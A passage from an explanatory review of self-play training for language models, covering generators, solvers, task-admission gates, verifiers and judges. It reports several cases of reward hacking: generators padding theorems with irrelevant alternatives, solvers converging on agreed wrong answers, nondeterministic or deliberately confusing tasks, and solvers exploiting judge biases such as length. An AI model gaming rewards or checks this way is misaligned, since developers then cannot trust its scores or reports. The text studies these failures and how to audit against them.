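When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the generator began to exploit the difficulty score. Over 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions with parts joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. A statement like "A or B or C" is true if any one of its parts is true, so a generator can add irrelevant parts that make a theorem harder to work through without making it false. Without the guide, the solver received more provable theorems but proved fewer of the original ones.

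The guide's effect on the final result was much smaller than its effect on the generator's writing. The estimated ceilings were 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the estimate varied by about 1.1%, so the gap is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in one fit. Still, the guided run was ahead throughout training. The low share of "or" conclusions is weak evidence that the guide recognizes good mathematics, because it was instructed to mark such conclusions down. Bailey and colleagues wrote those instructions after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems and noted what was wrong with them. A developer in another domain would probably also have to review generated tasks before writing the guide's instructions.

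Showing the generator the unproved theorems mattered more than the guide did. A version with neither produced plenty of difficult theorems but did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, while the version that lacked only the guide did much better. *GASP* applies the same idea to programming. Its generator writes an easier version of a hard real problem, then a harder version of that easier one, so the tasks move toward the original. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, this improved the share of problems solved within 20 attempts by 2.5% over self-play without such targets.

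A developer might keep the generator from learning bad behavior by not training it. Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, for example, used a frozen model to generate related problems. In Bailey and colleagues' test, using a frozen generator worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than using a trained generator, even one trained without a guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen generator tended to write, which left fewer useful ones to learn from.

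The solver can also stop the generator from learning. Bailey and colleagues tried training the solver with CISPO, a method that compares attempts within a group as GRPO does. The solver's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are, fell rapidly. Eight nearly identical attempts usually all succeed or all fail, so most solve rates became 0 or 1 and the generator received almost no reward. The final result was essentially the same as with no generator. Entropy stayed stable with the method they chose instead. CISPO might still work with an added reward for varied outputs, but they did not test this.

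### When the tasks become too similar

Rewarding a generator for difficulty gives it no incentive to try a new subject once it finds a kind of question that earns high reward. R-Zero penalizes similar wording within a batch, but a generator can avoid the penalty by rewording the same underlying question.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that most of R-Zero's loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds. Measures based on shared wording barely changed, so a developer tracking only those would have missed the loss. After five rounds with an eight-billion-parameter model, only 6.4% of the generated problems were in the difficulty range used for training. The solver averaged 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, only slightly above its 38.9% before training.

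To address this, they forbid a random part of the generator's vocabulary in each batch, apart from the symbols it needs for formatting. A generator that relies on one template will often be unable to use some of the template's words and have to write something else. Because the forbidden words keep changing, it can't rely on a fixed set of substitutes either. With 25% of the vocabulary removed, 17.6% of the problems were in the right range, and the solver's average rose to 43.8%, 4.4 points higher than with R-Zero alone.

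Some of the gains were on small competition tests with large margins of error, but Dineen and colleagues also tested the problems separately. They kept only the problems whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a fresh four-billion-parameter model on them. Models trained this way averaged 41.3% with problems written using vocabulary dropout, compared with 38.2% with R-Zero's problems.

The method does not always help. When the generator and solver both had four billion parameters, removing 15% of the vocabulary raised the average score by one point, but removing 25% lowered it by nearly two. The method also lowered the average by 1.4 points when an eight-billion-parameter generator wrote tasks for a four-billion-parameter solver. It made the generator's own answers about 7% less accurate.

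Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, rewards variety of subject directly. The method, Prism, sorts about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning. It then keeps a running count, $n$, of how many generated problems fall into each group, with older problems counting for less. If $\bar{n}$ is the average count, a problem's reward is

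$$g(s)\left(1 + 5e^{-n/\bar{n}}\right)$$

The first factor, $g(s)$, is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree and is zero below 50% or above 90%. The second factor is 6 for a group with no recent problems, about 2.8 for a group with an average number and about 1.2 for a group with three times the average. Because the reward is a product, a problem of the wrong difficulty earns no reward, even if its subject is unusual. Prism did better than five other self-play methods on six of seven mathematics benchmarks. However, its groups come from existing problems, so it can reward the generator for covering known subjects more evenly but can't recognize a new one.

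Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, tries to keep the generator from drifting by showing it up to five human-written questions before it writes its own. With a pool of about 11,600 human-written questions, 5% of a larger collection, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for R-Zero. A model trained on the whole collection averaged 56.0%. The solver also trained on the human questions, so better generated tasks may explain only part of the improvement.

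### Rewarding the direction of learning

Two tasks with the same solve rate can teach very different things. A direct way to compare them is to train a copy of the solver on each and see which copy improves more on a separate set of problems. SOAR, another 2026 method, does this for groups of tasks, but the extra training takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay*'s version of SOAR needed 16 short training runs for every step of the main loop.

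*CompassPlay* estimates the benefit without any extra training runs. For any worked solution, one can calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the solver's error on that solution changes as each parameter changes. Let $g$ be the gradient for a generated task and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for a set of reference problems that represent the ability the developer wants. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the generated task lowers the error on the reference problems by about

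$$\eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

where the brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This number can be large just because $g$ is large, so *CompassPlay* divides by the lengths of both gradients:

$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the reference gradient is (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with the reference, but its gradient has length 5, so its reward is 3/5, or 0.6. A task with gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of only 1, but it gets a reward of 1 because its gradient points in the same direction as the reference. Tasks that the solver always or never completes aren't eligible for this reward.

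In the Absolute Zero loop, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs of each. Calculating gradients meant the runs needed about a third more computation. When both methods had used 69 hours of processor time, the advantage was 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

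The same reward initially failed in theorem proving. *CompassPlay* used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems, but showed the generator a theorem that the solver had already proved and used the gradient of that proof as the reference. The generator could match the gradient most reliably by rewriting the same theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, and an earlier check found that 77.5% only changed the names. Multiplying the reward by the share of wording that was new brought the copying rate below 0.5%. This version reached the difficulty reward's final total with 40% less processor time. However, after 150 rounds it had proved only 21 more theorems (2,031 against 2,010), and each method was run only once. In the coding experiment, the generator could not copy the reference problems because it never saw them.

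### Generated programs and natural data

Developers use a reference set to show the generator what they want. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested whether a generator could produce useful training data without a reference set. Their September 2026 experiment started with two small networks, a generator and a solver, both with random parameters. The generator wrote short programs in a minimal programming language, a computer ran them, and the solver learned to predict each byte of the output from the bytes before it. Text, images and sound can all be stored as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, so the same solver can attempt any of them.

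Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding outputs that were hard to predict, but a program could then earn reward by printing random bytes, which the solver can't learn to predict. Their final reward compares the direction in which the solver's parameters have moved since the halfway point of training so far with the direction in which the new output would move them. Random bytes earn little because they push the parameters in no consistent direction, and patterns the solver has mastered earn little because they hardly move the parameters. An output earns a high reward if it extends something the solver has recently been learning.

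They then tested the solver on natural data it had never trained on, including web text, photographs, speech, melodies and human DNA. Its predictions improved along a smooth curve as self-play used more computing power, much as they do when models train on natural data. The solver also learned to infer simple rules, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples in its input. Within 512 rounds, the generator had written programs that produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these appeared among 164 million randomly written programs.

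Cowsik and colleagues compared rewards using networks with about a million parameters. The table shows the average error in bits per byte, where lower is better and uniform guessing scores 8.

| Source of programs | Web text | Photographs | Melodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with the final reward | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.20 |
| Same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 3.26 |
| Reward for the measured drop in error | 7.40 | 7.59 | 4.14 |
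| Random programs, no generator | 7.75 | 7.83 | 7.09 |

The final reward was the best of these on all three. But with shuffled rewards, which carry no information about which programs are good, the system still improved on random programs by about three-quarters as much as it did with the final reward on text and melodies. Much of the benefit must therefore come from other parts of the system, which also reuses and modifies earlier programs.

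Self-play worked better than training on randomly generated grammars, a fixed source with no co-evolution, for images, music and speech, but worse for text and code. After self-play, a network needed 320 million bytes of audio to finish learning, compared with 496 million for one that started from scratch. This comparison leaves out the self-play itself, and most of the difference in accuracy had disappeared by the end. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is not yet known whether self-play would help a large language model. Cowsik and colleagues also used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so natural data had a small influence on training.

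### Whether a closed loop runs out of things to learn

Liu and colleagues argue that better difficulty rewards alone cannot keep self-play going. In their view, a loop stalls when its new tasks stop adding learnable information, even if the tasks still look difficult. By learnable information, they mean patterns that a model with limited memory and computing power can pick up and reuse.

To estimate it, they train a model on the generated data and compare how surprised it is by each item before learning it with how surprised the finished model is by the same item. If $P_i(z_i)$ is the probability that the model gives item $z_i$ just before training on it, and $P_M(z_i)$ is the probability that the finished model gives it, the estimate is

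$$\sum_i \log\frac{P_M(z_i)}{P_i(z_i)}$$

For a sequence such as 010101, the model learns the pattern almost immediately, so the total is small. For coin tosses, training should not improve the model's predictions, so the total is again small. The total is large only for data with a pattern that takes time to learn.

Liu and colleagues argue that a model can gain new abilities in a closed loop because some problems are much easier to set than to solve. For example, a generator can multiply two prime numbers and give the solver the task of finding them from the product. The task contains no outside information, but a solver that learns to do it has gained an ability. If the primes are too large, though, the solver can't find any pattern and the task might as well be random. Liu and colleagues propose three ways to keep a loop supplied with learnable tasks. The generator and judge should improve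 along with the solver, the model should get more parameters or more time per problem as the tasks get harder, and the loop should search for outside material that suits the solver's current level.

When Liu and colleagues ran the Absolute Zero loop, their estimate of learnable information fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the generator's problems became repetitive. This fits their argument but does not show that a lack of learnable information caused the decline. The estimate also depends on the model used to make it, since it first rose and then fell as they used larger solvers on the same data. They acknowledge that a pattern can be learnable without being useful for the task a developer cares about.

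Other results support part of the argument. Dineen and colleagues found that problems written with vocabulary dropout contained about 35% more learnable information and trained better solvers. Self-Guided Self-Play kept proving new theorems for 200 rounds, and its generator always had a list of unproved theorems from outside the loop. Cowsik and colleagues' result is evidence against the argument, because a similar estimate rose steadily as their generator trained, although no outside data entered the training.

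The difference may lie in what each loop had left to learn. Cowsik and colleagues' networks started with random parameters, so they still had to learn basic patterns such as copying and counting, which a pretrained language model has already learned from text. Cowsik and colleagues also distinguish patterns that occur in many kinds of data from facts about a particular world. A generator can find the patterns by running programs, but the solver can't learn which city is the capital of France from programs the generator writes by itself.

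## Admitting only tasks whose answers can be trusted

A generator that asks for the capital of France must also supply the answer, or the loop cannot score the solver. If it supplies the wrong city, training rewards the solver for learning a mistake. Developers therefore filter generated tasks through a gate before training, mainly to keep out tasks that have no single right answer or come with a wrong one.

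### Where an answer key comes from

Some loops get the answer by running code, as Absolute Zero does. In formal proof, a checker can examine any proof the solver writes, so nobody needs to know the proof in advance. In a simulated world, the generator can carry out a task itself and save the final state for comparison. When none of these is available, developers often rely on a majority vote among the solver's answers, or use a rubric if the task has no single answer.

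| Source of the answer | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | What the program printed this time | The output may change from run to run |
| Unit tests | The solution works in the tested cases | It may fail in other cases |
| Checking a proof | The solution meets the written specification | The specification may omit something important |
| A saved state | It is possible to reach this state | The instructions may fit a different state, or several |
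| Majority vote | Which answer the solver gives most often | That answer may be wrong |

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose 12 of 16 attempts at a problem agree on a wrong answer and the other four give the right one. One common reward is the share of attempts that gave the same answer, so each wrong attempt earns 0.75 and each right one earns 0.25. Under GRPO, the wrong attempts get an advantage of +0.58 and the right ones get −1.73. A reliable check would have given −0.58 and +1.73, so the vote reverses the update without weakening it.

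Collecting more votes does not help with such a problem. If the solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 25% of the time with 11 attempts and only about 2% with 101. Voting works when the solver's most common answer is right, which is more likely on easy problems. But rewarding a generator for difficulty encourages it to produce fewer of these.

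In each round, *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had its generator write 8,000 mathematics questions and its solver answer each one ten times. It kept a question only if between three and seven answers matched the most common one. This filter removes many ambiguous questions, on which the answers scatter, but also the questions with the most agreement, where the most common answer is most trustworthy.

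Judged against GPT-4o's answers, sampled labels were right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Against Gemini's answers, they were right 71%, 56% and 49% of the time, then 42% in a fourth round. Both reference models can make mistakes, but accuracy declined steeply in both comparisons. Voting still helped, since no version of the solver got more than 50.5% of the third round's questions right in a single attempt. Chengsong Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that the declining accuracy is a fundamental problem for models that train themselves.

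Despite these errors, the four-billion-parameter solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Wrong labels are probably not the only cause of the fall. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the larger model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on self-generated data also reduces variety or amplifies a model's existing biases.

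Even this weak gate was useful. Without it, the solver averaged 26.7 on general reasoning benchmarks instead of 31.2, barely above the untrained model's 26.3. Keeping the generator and solver as separate models also helped. When one model did both jobs, only 33% of the labels were right by the third round, and its mathematics scores fell after the first round.

### The same rewards with and without a gate

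Many researchers have responded to collapse by designing better rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gate, which decides which tasks enter training, matters more. The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, as both generator and solver. The generator writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts what the function will print. When the gate is on, a task enters training only if the program runs and prints the same output when run again. When the gate is off, every response in a readable format enters.

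They also varied both rewards. The solver earned reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its other 15 attempts. The generator earned $1-s$, where $s$ is the solve rate over eight attempts, measured against either the real output or the generator's own proposed answer.

A second version of the task used a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, if $x$ is 2 and $y$ is 3, the expression MAX(x, ADD(x, y)) evaluates to 5. Every accepted expression evaluates to exactly one whole number, and the model cannot have seen this language before training. The table lists the solver's accuracy on separate test problems for seven combinations.

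| Solve rate measured against | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Generator's claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Generator's claim | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
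| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Generator's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the solver learned in every run with the gate, and training collapsed in every run without it. The same pattern held on tests of two other skills, writing code and working out a program's input from its output. The third row of results is the most surprising, because neither reward used the real output. The gate only ensured that each task had an answer, without revealing it to the solver, and in this experiment that was enough for agreement to keep tracking correctness.

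Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer 16 times, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, it was earning nearly the full reward with almost no correct answers. By then every advantage was zero, so training could no longer push the solver back toward correct answers.

A solver rewarded for matching the real output failed because the output became unreliable. The generator wrote programs whose results depended on arbitrary details of execution, such as the order in which Python lists the members of a set. The recorded output was only one of several possible ones, so a solver could reason correctly and still receive no reward. This explains the lack of progress better than the fall to near zero, since an uninformative reward should leave the solver roughly where it started.

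The small language rules out ambiguous outputs, which are part of what the gate is meant to filter out. Solvers rewarded for matching the real output stayed near their starting accuracy even with the gate off. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, so ambiguous programs are not necessary for that kind of collapse. The gains with the gate on are less certain, because the test had only 150 problems and a rise from 0.53 to about 0.6 is not much larger than the sampling error.

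### Why access to the truth sped up the collapse

With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the solver in Python collapsed sooner when the generator's reward depended on the real output than when it depended on the generator's own claims, although one would expect the real output to make the generator less harmful. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the generator writing cleaner, better structured programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to agree with one another. Since the solver earned reward for any agreement, right or wrong, it began giving the same answer every time sooner.

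Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how fast they got there. In the small language, the generator that was checked against the truth ended with the better solver, at 0.38 compared with 0.18, so the effect may depend on the task. Developers can still conclude that giving the generator better information does not make up for a solver reward that ignores correctness.

### How much a gate can leak

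Pu and colleagues then made the gate imperfect by admitting each failing Python program with a fixed probability, the leak rate. They rewarded the solver for agreement.

At a leak rate of 5%, accuracy on the output-prediction test barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak rate but only 0.004 at 40%. This collapse did not show up in a broader test that mixed several kinds of task, where the score at a 40% leak rate was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. That score fell below its starting value only at a leak rate of 70%.

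Another run used a strict gate for 150 steps, followed by a 5% leak. Its solver kept up with the strict run until step 400, but at step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. Oddly, the run that leaked 5% from the beginning did much better. Results may vary a good deal between runs, so these leak rates serve as a warning but don't give other developers a safe limit to copy.

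Even with a strict gate, the solver eventually stopped improving. Late in training, under 1% of the generator's proposals were eligible for the training pool. A task had to be valid and suit the solver's current level, and the generator had few new tasks of the right difficulty left to offer. Learning was fast for the first 160 steps, slowed while the solver practiced on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stopped. Raising the leak rate to 20% did not make more tasks eligible, so a developer who wants more tasks should look for new material, such as occasional tasks from outside the loop.

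These experiments used one small model and two narrow tasks in which the solver predicts an output. A test that runs a program twice suits those tasks unusually well. The results do not show that every good gate prevents collapse, or that no reward could work without a gate. Rewards may also still matter once the answers are sound. In Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving experiments, for example, the generator filled its theorems with irrelevant alternatives even though a checker examined every proof.

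### Why a fixed task set tolerates more errors

When the tasks do not change, a model can learn from a judge that makes many mistakes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 374 Python problems with three tests each. For each group of attempts, they reversed every test result with probability $p$.

Reversing a group's results changes the sign of every advantage, because the attempts that were above average are now below it by the same amount. If $A$ is an attempt's correct advantage, its average advantage under this noise is

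$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

With 20% of groups reversed, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its full strength. At 50%, the average update is zero. The experiments fit this reasoning. The model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the error-free result at every tested noise level up to 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped sharply at 40%. The estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

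Random reversals are less harmful than a real judge's errors, because Plesner and colleagues drew new ones each time the model saw a problem. A language model used as a judge may repeat the same mistake every time it sees a problem, and a solver can learn to exploit it. In the same setting, a four-billion-parameter judge produced a solver with a best score of 0.704, compared with 0.900 for real tests. The scores this judge gave kept rising while the solver's real performance fell. A 30-billion-parameter judge produced a solver with a best score of 0.871, though Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once.

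Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a general condition for learning from an unreliable judge. Let $J$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$. If $p$ now stands for the share of the solver's answers that are wrong, their simplified model gives its rate of change as

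$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything here except $J$ is positive as long as the solver gives some right and some wrong answers. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers become rarer, and judging errors only slow the process down. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change. If it is below zero, the solver gets worse. Training a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems reproduced the switch at zero.

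Pu and colleagues apply the same index to their gate, which accepts every valid task and a share of invalid ones equal to the leak rate. At a 40% leak rate, $J$ is 0.6, far above zero, yet the solver collapsed. The comparison is loose, because Rad and colleagues describe a judge of answers rather than a filter for tasks, and Pu and colleagues' solver earned reward for agreement. But there is good reason to expect a loop to tolerate fewer errors than a fixed set of tasks, because the loop's generator can learn to produce a larger share of bad tasks.

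Tasks with wrong answer keys make the solver fail, and the generator is rewarded for those failures. Suppose 1 in 100 tasks has a wrong key, and each round of training doubles the ratio of these tasks to sound ones. After five rounds, 24% of the tasks would have wrong keys. Giving no reward for unsolved tasks slows this growth, but it still rewards tasks whose wrong key a few attempts happen to match.

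### Formal verification

A proof checker offers strong protection against wrong solutions. In Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues' *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), the generator writes a specification, a mathematical statement of which inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in Rust, along with the proof steps needed to verify it. A tool called Verus accepts the program only if it can prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

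Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because it cannot complete the proof. Punishing every rejected attempt would teach the solver to avoid some correct programs, so Wilf and colleagues train the solver only on accepted programs. A separate check removes invalid specifications. 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed, so attempting all of them would have taken the solver about 2.1 times as much computation.

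Wilf and colleagues started with a three-billion-parameter model and 274 specifications from an existing collection. After training, the model solved 25.3% of problems from a separate benchmark, MBPP, on the first attempt, compared with 11.0% for a model trained the same way without newly generated specifications. They report a 9.6-fold improvement from training directly on the benchmark's specifications, without their solutions. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison model solved only 3.8% of the problems, fewer than an existing system that used only prompting.

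In ablation tests, the solver's score on MBPP fell most, from 25.3% to 11.3%, when it trained on all its programs, including those Verus had rejected. When the generator no longer saw how difficult earlier tasks had been, the score fell only to 23.0%.

Formal verification cannot show whether a specification describes the intended behavior. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

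### Planted bugs

Most software has tests and no formal specification. *Learning to Solve and Verify* has the model write the tests as well as the code. This improved an eight-billion-parameter model's code generation by 19.6% and the accuracy of its tests by 17.5%, both relative to the starting scores. However, a model that misunderstands a problem may write tests that confirm the misunderstanding.

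Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, start with real software projects, where the original code already works. The generator finds a project's tests, plants a bug, and then removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. The solver sees which tests changed and has to repair the code until they pass in their original form. Before a bug enters training, a program runs several checks, including these:

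- The selected tests pass on the original code.
- The bug makes at least a minimum number of them fail.
- Weakening the tests hides at least some of those failures.
- Every changed file contributes to the bug. The program restores one file at a time and confirms that at least one failing test then passes.

The loop also deletes the project's history so that the solver can't look up the original code there. It restores the original test files before scoring a repair, so the solver gains nothing by editing the tests.

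With a 32-billion-parameter model, this training raised scores by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. It also did better than training on the same projects with problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Training only on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well, which supports the case for a generator that keeps changing. Rewarding the generator for bugs of suitable difficulty made almost no difference compared with rewarding it for any bug that passed the checks. This agrees with Pu and colleagues' view that the gate that admits tasks matters more than the details of the reward.

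Wei and colleagues also explain how a generator could pass every check and teach the solver nothing. It could plant a function that fails at random and make the code too confusing for the solver to find it. However long the solver trained, it would keep succeeding at whatever rate earned the generator the most reward. Running each solution twice would catch simple randomness, but not a function that calculates its "random" number from the text of the solver's code, because the same code would always give the same result.

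A generator could also stick to one narrow kind of task and keep making it longer, such as multiplication with more and more digits. Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on many real projects, keeping the generator close to its original instructions, and not training it long enough to find strategies like this.

### Saved states for long tasks

Many useful tasks, such as moving information between several apps, take dozens of steps. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) has the generator explore a simulated environment, choose a task and carry it out. The system saves the environment's state after each subtask the generator marks and again at the end. The solver then starts from the same initial state with only the written instructions. It scores 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise the fraction of subtasks it completed.

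Partial rewards are useful when every attempt fails, which would give GRPO nothing to learn from if only the final state counted. If $q_j$ is the chance that a failed attempt completes exactly $j$ subtasks, the chance that all $G$ failed attempts complete the same number is

$$\sum_j q_j^G$$

If eight attempts are each equally likely to complete zero, one or two subtasks, the chance that all eight complete the same number is about 0.05%. Almost every group therefore contains some attempts that did better than others.

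On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a four-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 17% to 85%. A version of R-Zero that used the solver's most common final state as the answer key reached only 24%. On AppWorld, where the solver operates simulated apps, a 30-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 25% to 60%, compared with 47% for the R-Zero version and 63% for training on human-written tasks. The R-Zero version also lacked the generator's exploration and the subtask rewards, so the saved answer key explains only part of the gap.

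A saved state proves that the task is possible, but not that the written instructions describe it correctly. Explorer-Zero's gate rejects instructions that name an app or object the generator never encountered. It could still accept instructions that leave out a necessary detail or that a different final state would satisfy equally well.

### Auditing a gate

A developer can look for these problems before a long run and continue checking during it.

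1. **Plant bad tasks.** Write at least 200 tasks for each known kind of fault, such as a wrong key, an output that varies or a missing detail, and mix them with sound tasks. Count how many of each the gate accepts. Even if it rejects all 200 tasks with a particular fault, the true leak rate for that fault could be as high as about 1.5%.
2. **Estimate how many bad tasks reach the solver.** If a share $b$ of proposals is bad, and the gate accepts a share $\ell$ of bad tasks and $a$ of good ones, the bad share of the training pool is
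$$\frac{b\ell}{b\ell + (1-b)a}$$
If 90% of proposals are bad, a gate with a 5% leak rate that accepts every good task produces a pool in which 31% of the tasks are bad.
3. **Check the answers again every round.** Compare about 200 accepted tasks with a source outside the loop, such as a program, an expert or a stronger model. If about 70% of the answers are right, the margin of error is around six points, small enough to detect a decline like R-Zero's.
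4. **Compare reward with accuracy on the same training tasks.** A growing gap between them was the earliest warning in Pu and colleagues' experiments. Test the trained skill separately as well, because a broad average can hide its collapse.
5. **Read the tasks that earn the generator the most.** Look for repeated tricks, unclear wording and difficulty that comes from length or confusion. Add each new fault to the planted tasks.
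6. **Try to cheat as the solver.** Submit an empty program, edit the tests and search the files for the answer. If any of these earns a reward, fix the judge before training continues.

The audit should be repeated as the generator changes, since a gate that stopped bad tasks in the first round may not stop those in the tenth. If the answers become less accurate or the gap in step 4 widens, the run should be stopped and the model restored to a version saved before that change began.

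## Finding an opponent where answers cannot be checked

A gate can reject a task that comes with a wrong answer, but an essay, a travel plan or a research proposal has no single right answer to check against. There is also no rule for deciding which of two essays is better, so the winner is whichever one the judge prefers. The solver therefore learns to do whatever raises the judge's score, which may not be the same as writing well.

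*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveys self-play studies of language models and finds them concentrated in domains where answers can be checked.

### How a solver outgrows its judge

Suppose a judge's score for an essay is its quality, as far as the judge can tell, plus a small bonus for length. Early in training, the solver's attempts at a task differ a lot in quality. If the standard deviation is 0.20 for quality and 0.02 for the bonus, and the two are unrelated, the correlation between the score and the bonus is

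$$\frac{0.02}{\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.02^2}} \approx 0.10$$

Length hardly matters at this stage. Later, most attempts are so good that the judge can barely distinguish them, and the standard deviation of its quality estimates falls to 0.01. The correlation between the score and the bonus is then about 0.89, so the longest essay usually gets the highest score. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, a tiny preference for length now pushes the solver as hard as a large difference in quality did before.

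A frozen judge can therefore improve a solver only up to a point, and training past that point may make the solver worse. Researchers call this over-optimization. The score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. A developer can subtract the effect of a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, from the score, but the solver may then exploit another bias.

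### How well models judge

Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead a judge, with 50 for each. A judge that guessed would be right about half the time. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average | Average with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
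| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| RM-R1, a reward model | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than guessing on length and formatting, so these features misled it. A solver could exploit this bias more easily than random errors. Rubrics helped every model, but even the best judge got about one example in six wrong. These examples are deliberately difficult, so accuracy on ordinary answers may well be higher.

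Research proposals are harder to judge because even experts disagree about them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers' estimated agreement was 53% when they worked alone, and 68% for the opinions they still held strongly after discussing them in pairs. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, for which estimated agreement was 77%.

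The best model the researchers tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. But the scores show no sign that this kind of judgment has improved with general ability.

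A judge that is right 60% of the time gives a model little to learn from. If its errors were random, the average update would keep only 20% of its strength, by the same reasoning that Plesner and colleagues applied to noisy tests. Their solver's performance dropped sharply at 40% noise.

The comparisons that a training loop needs may also be the hardest. GRPO always compares answers to the same prompt. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, but if those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same prompt, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

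A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time or a web search might help both. But a training loop needs thousands of judgments, so its judge will usually have to work quickly too.

Some judges approve almost everything. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts, LLaMA-3.3-70B recognized all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognized 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. Its score rose from 0.05 to 0.30 on the index that Rad and colleagues use, which is the share of good work accepted minus the share of bad work accepted. This is an old model, but the result shows how much a judge's verdicts can depend on the wording of its instructions.

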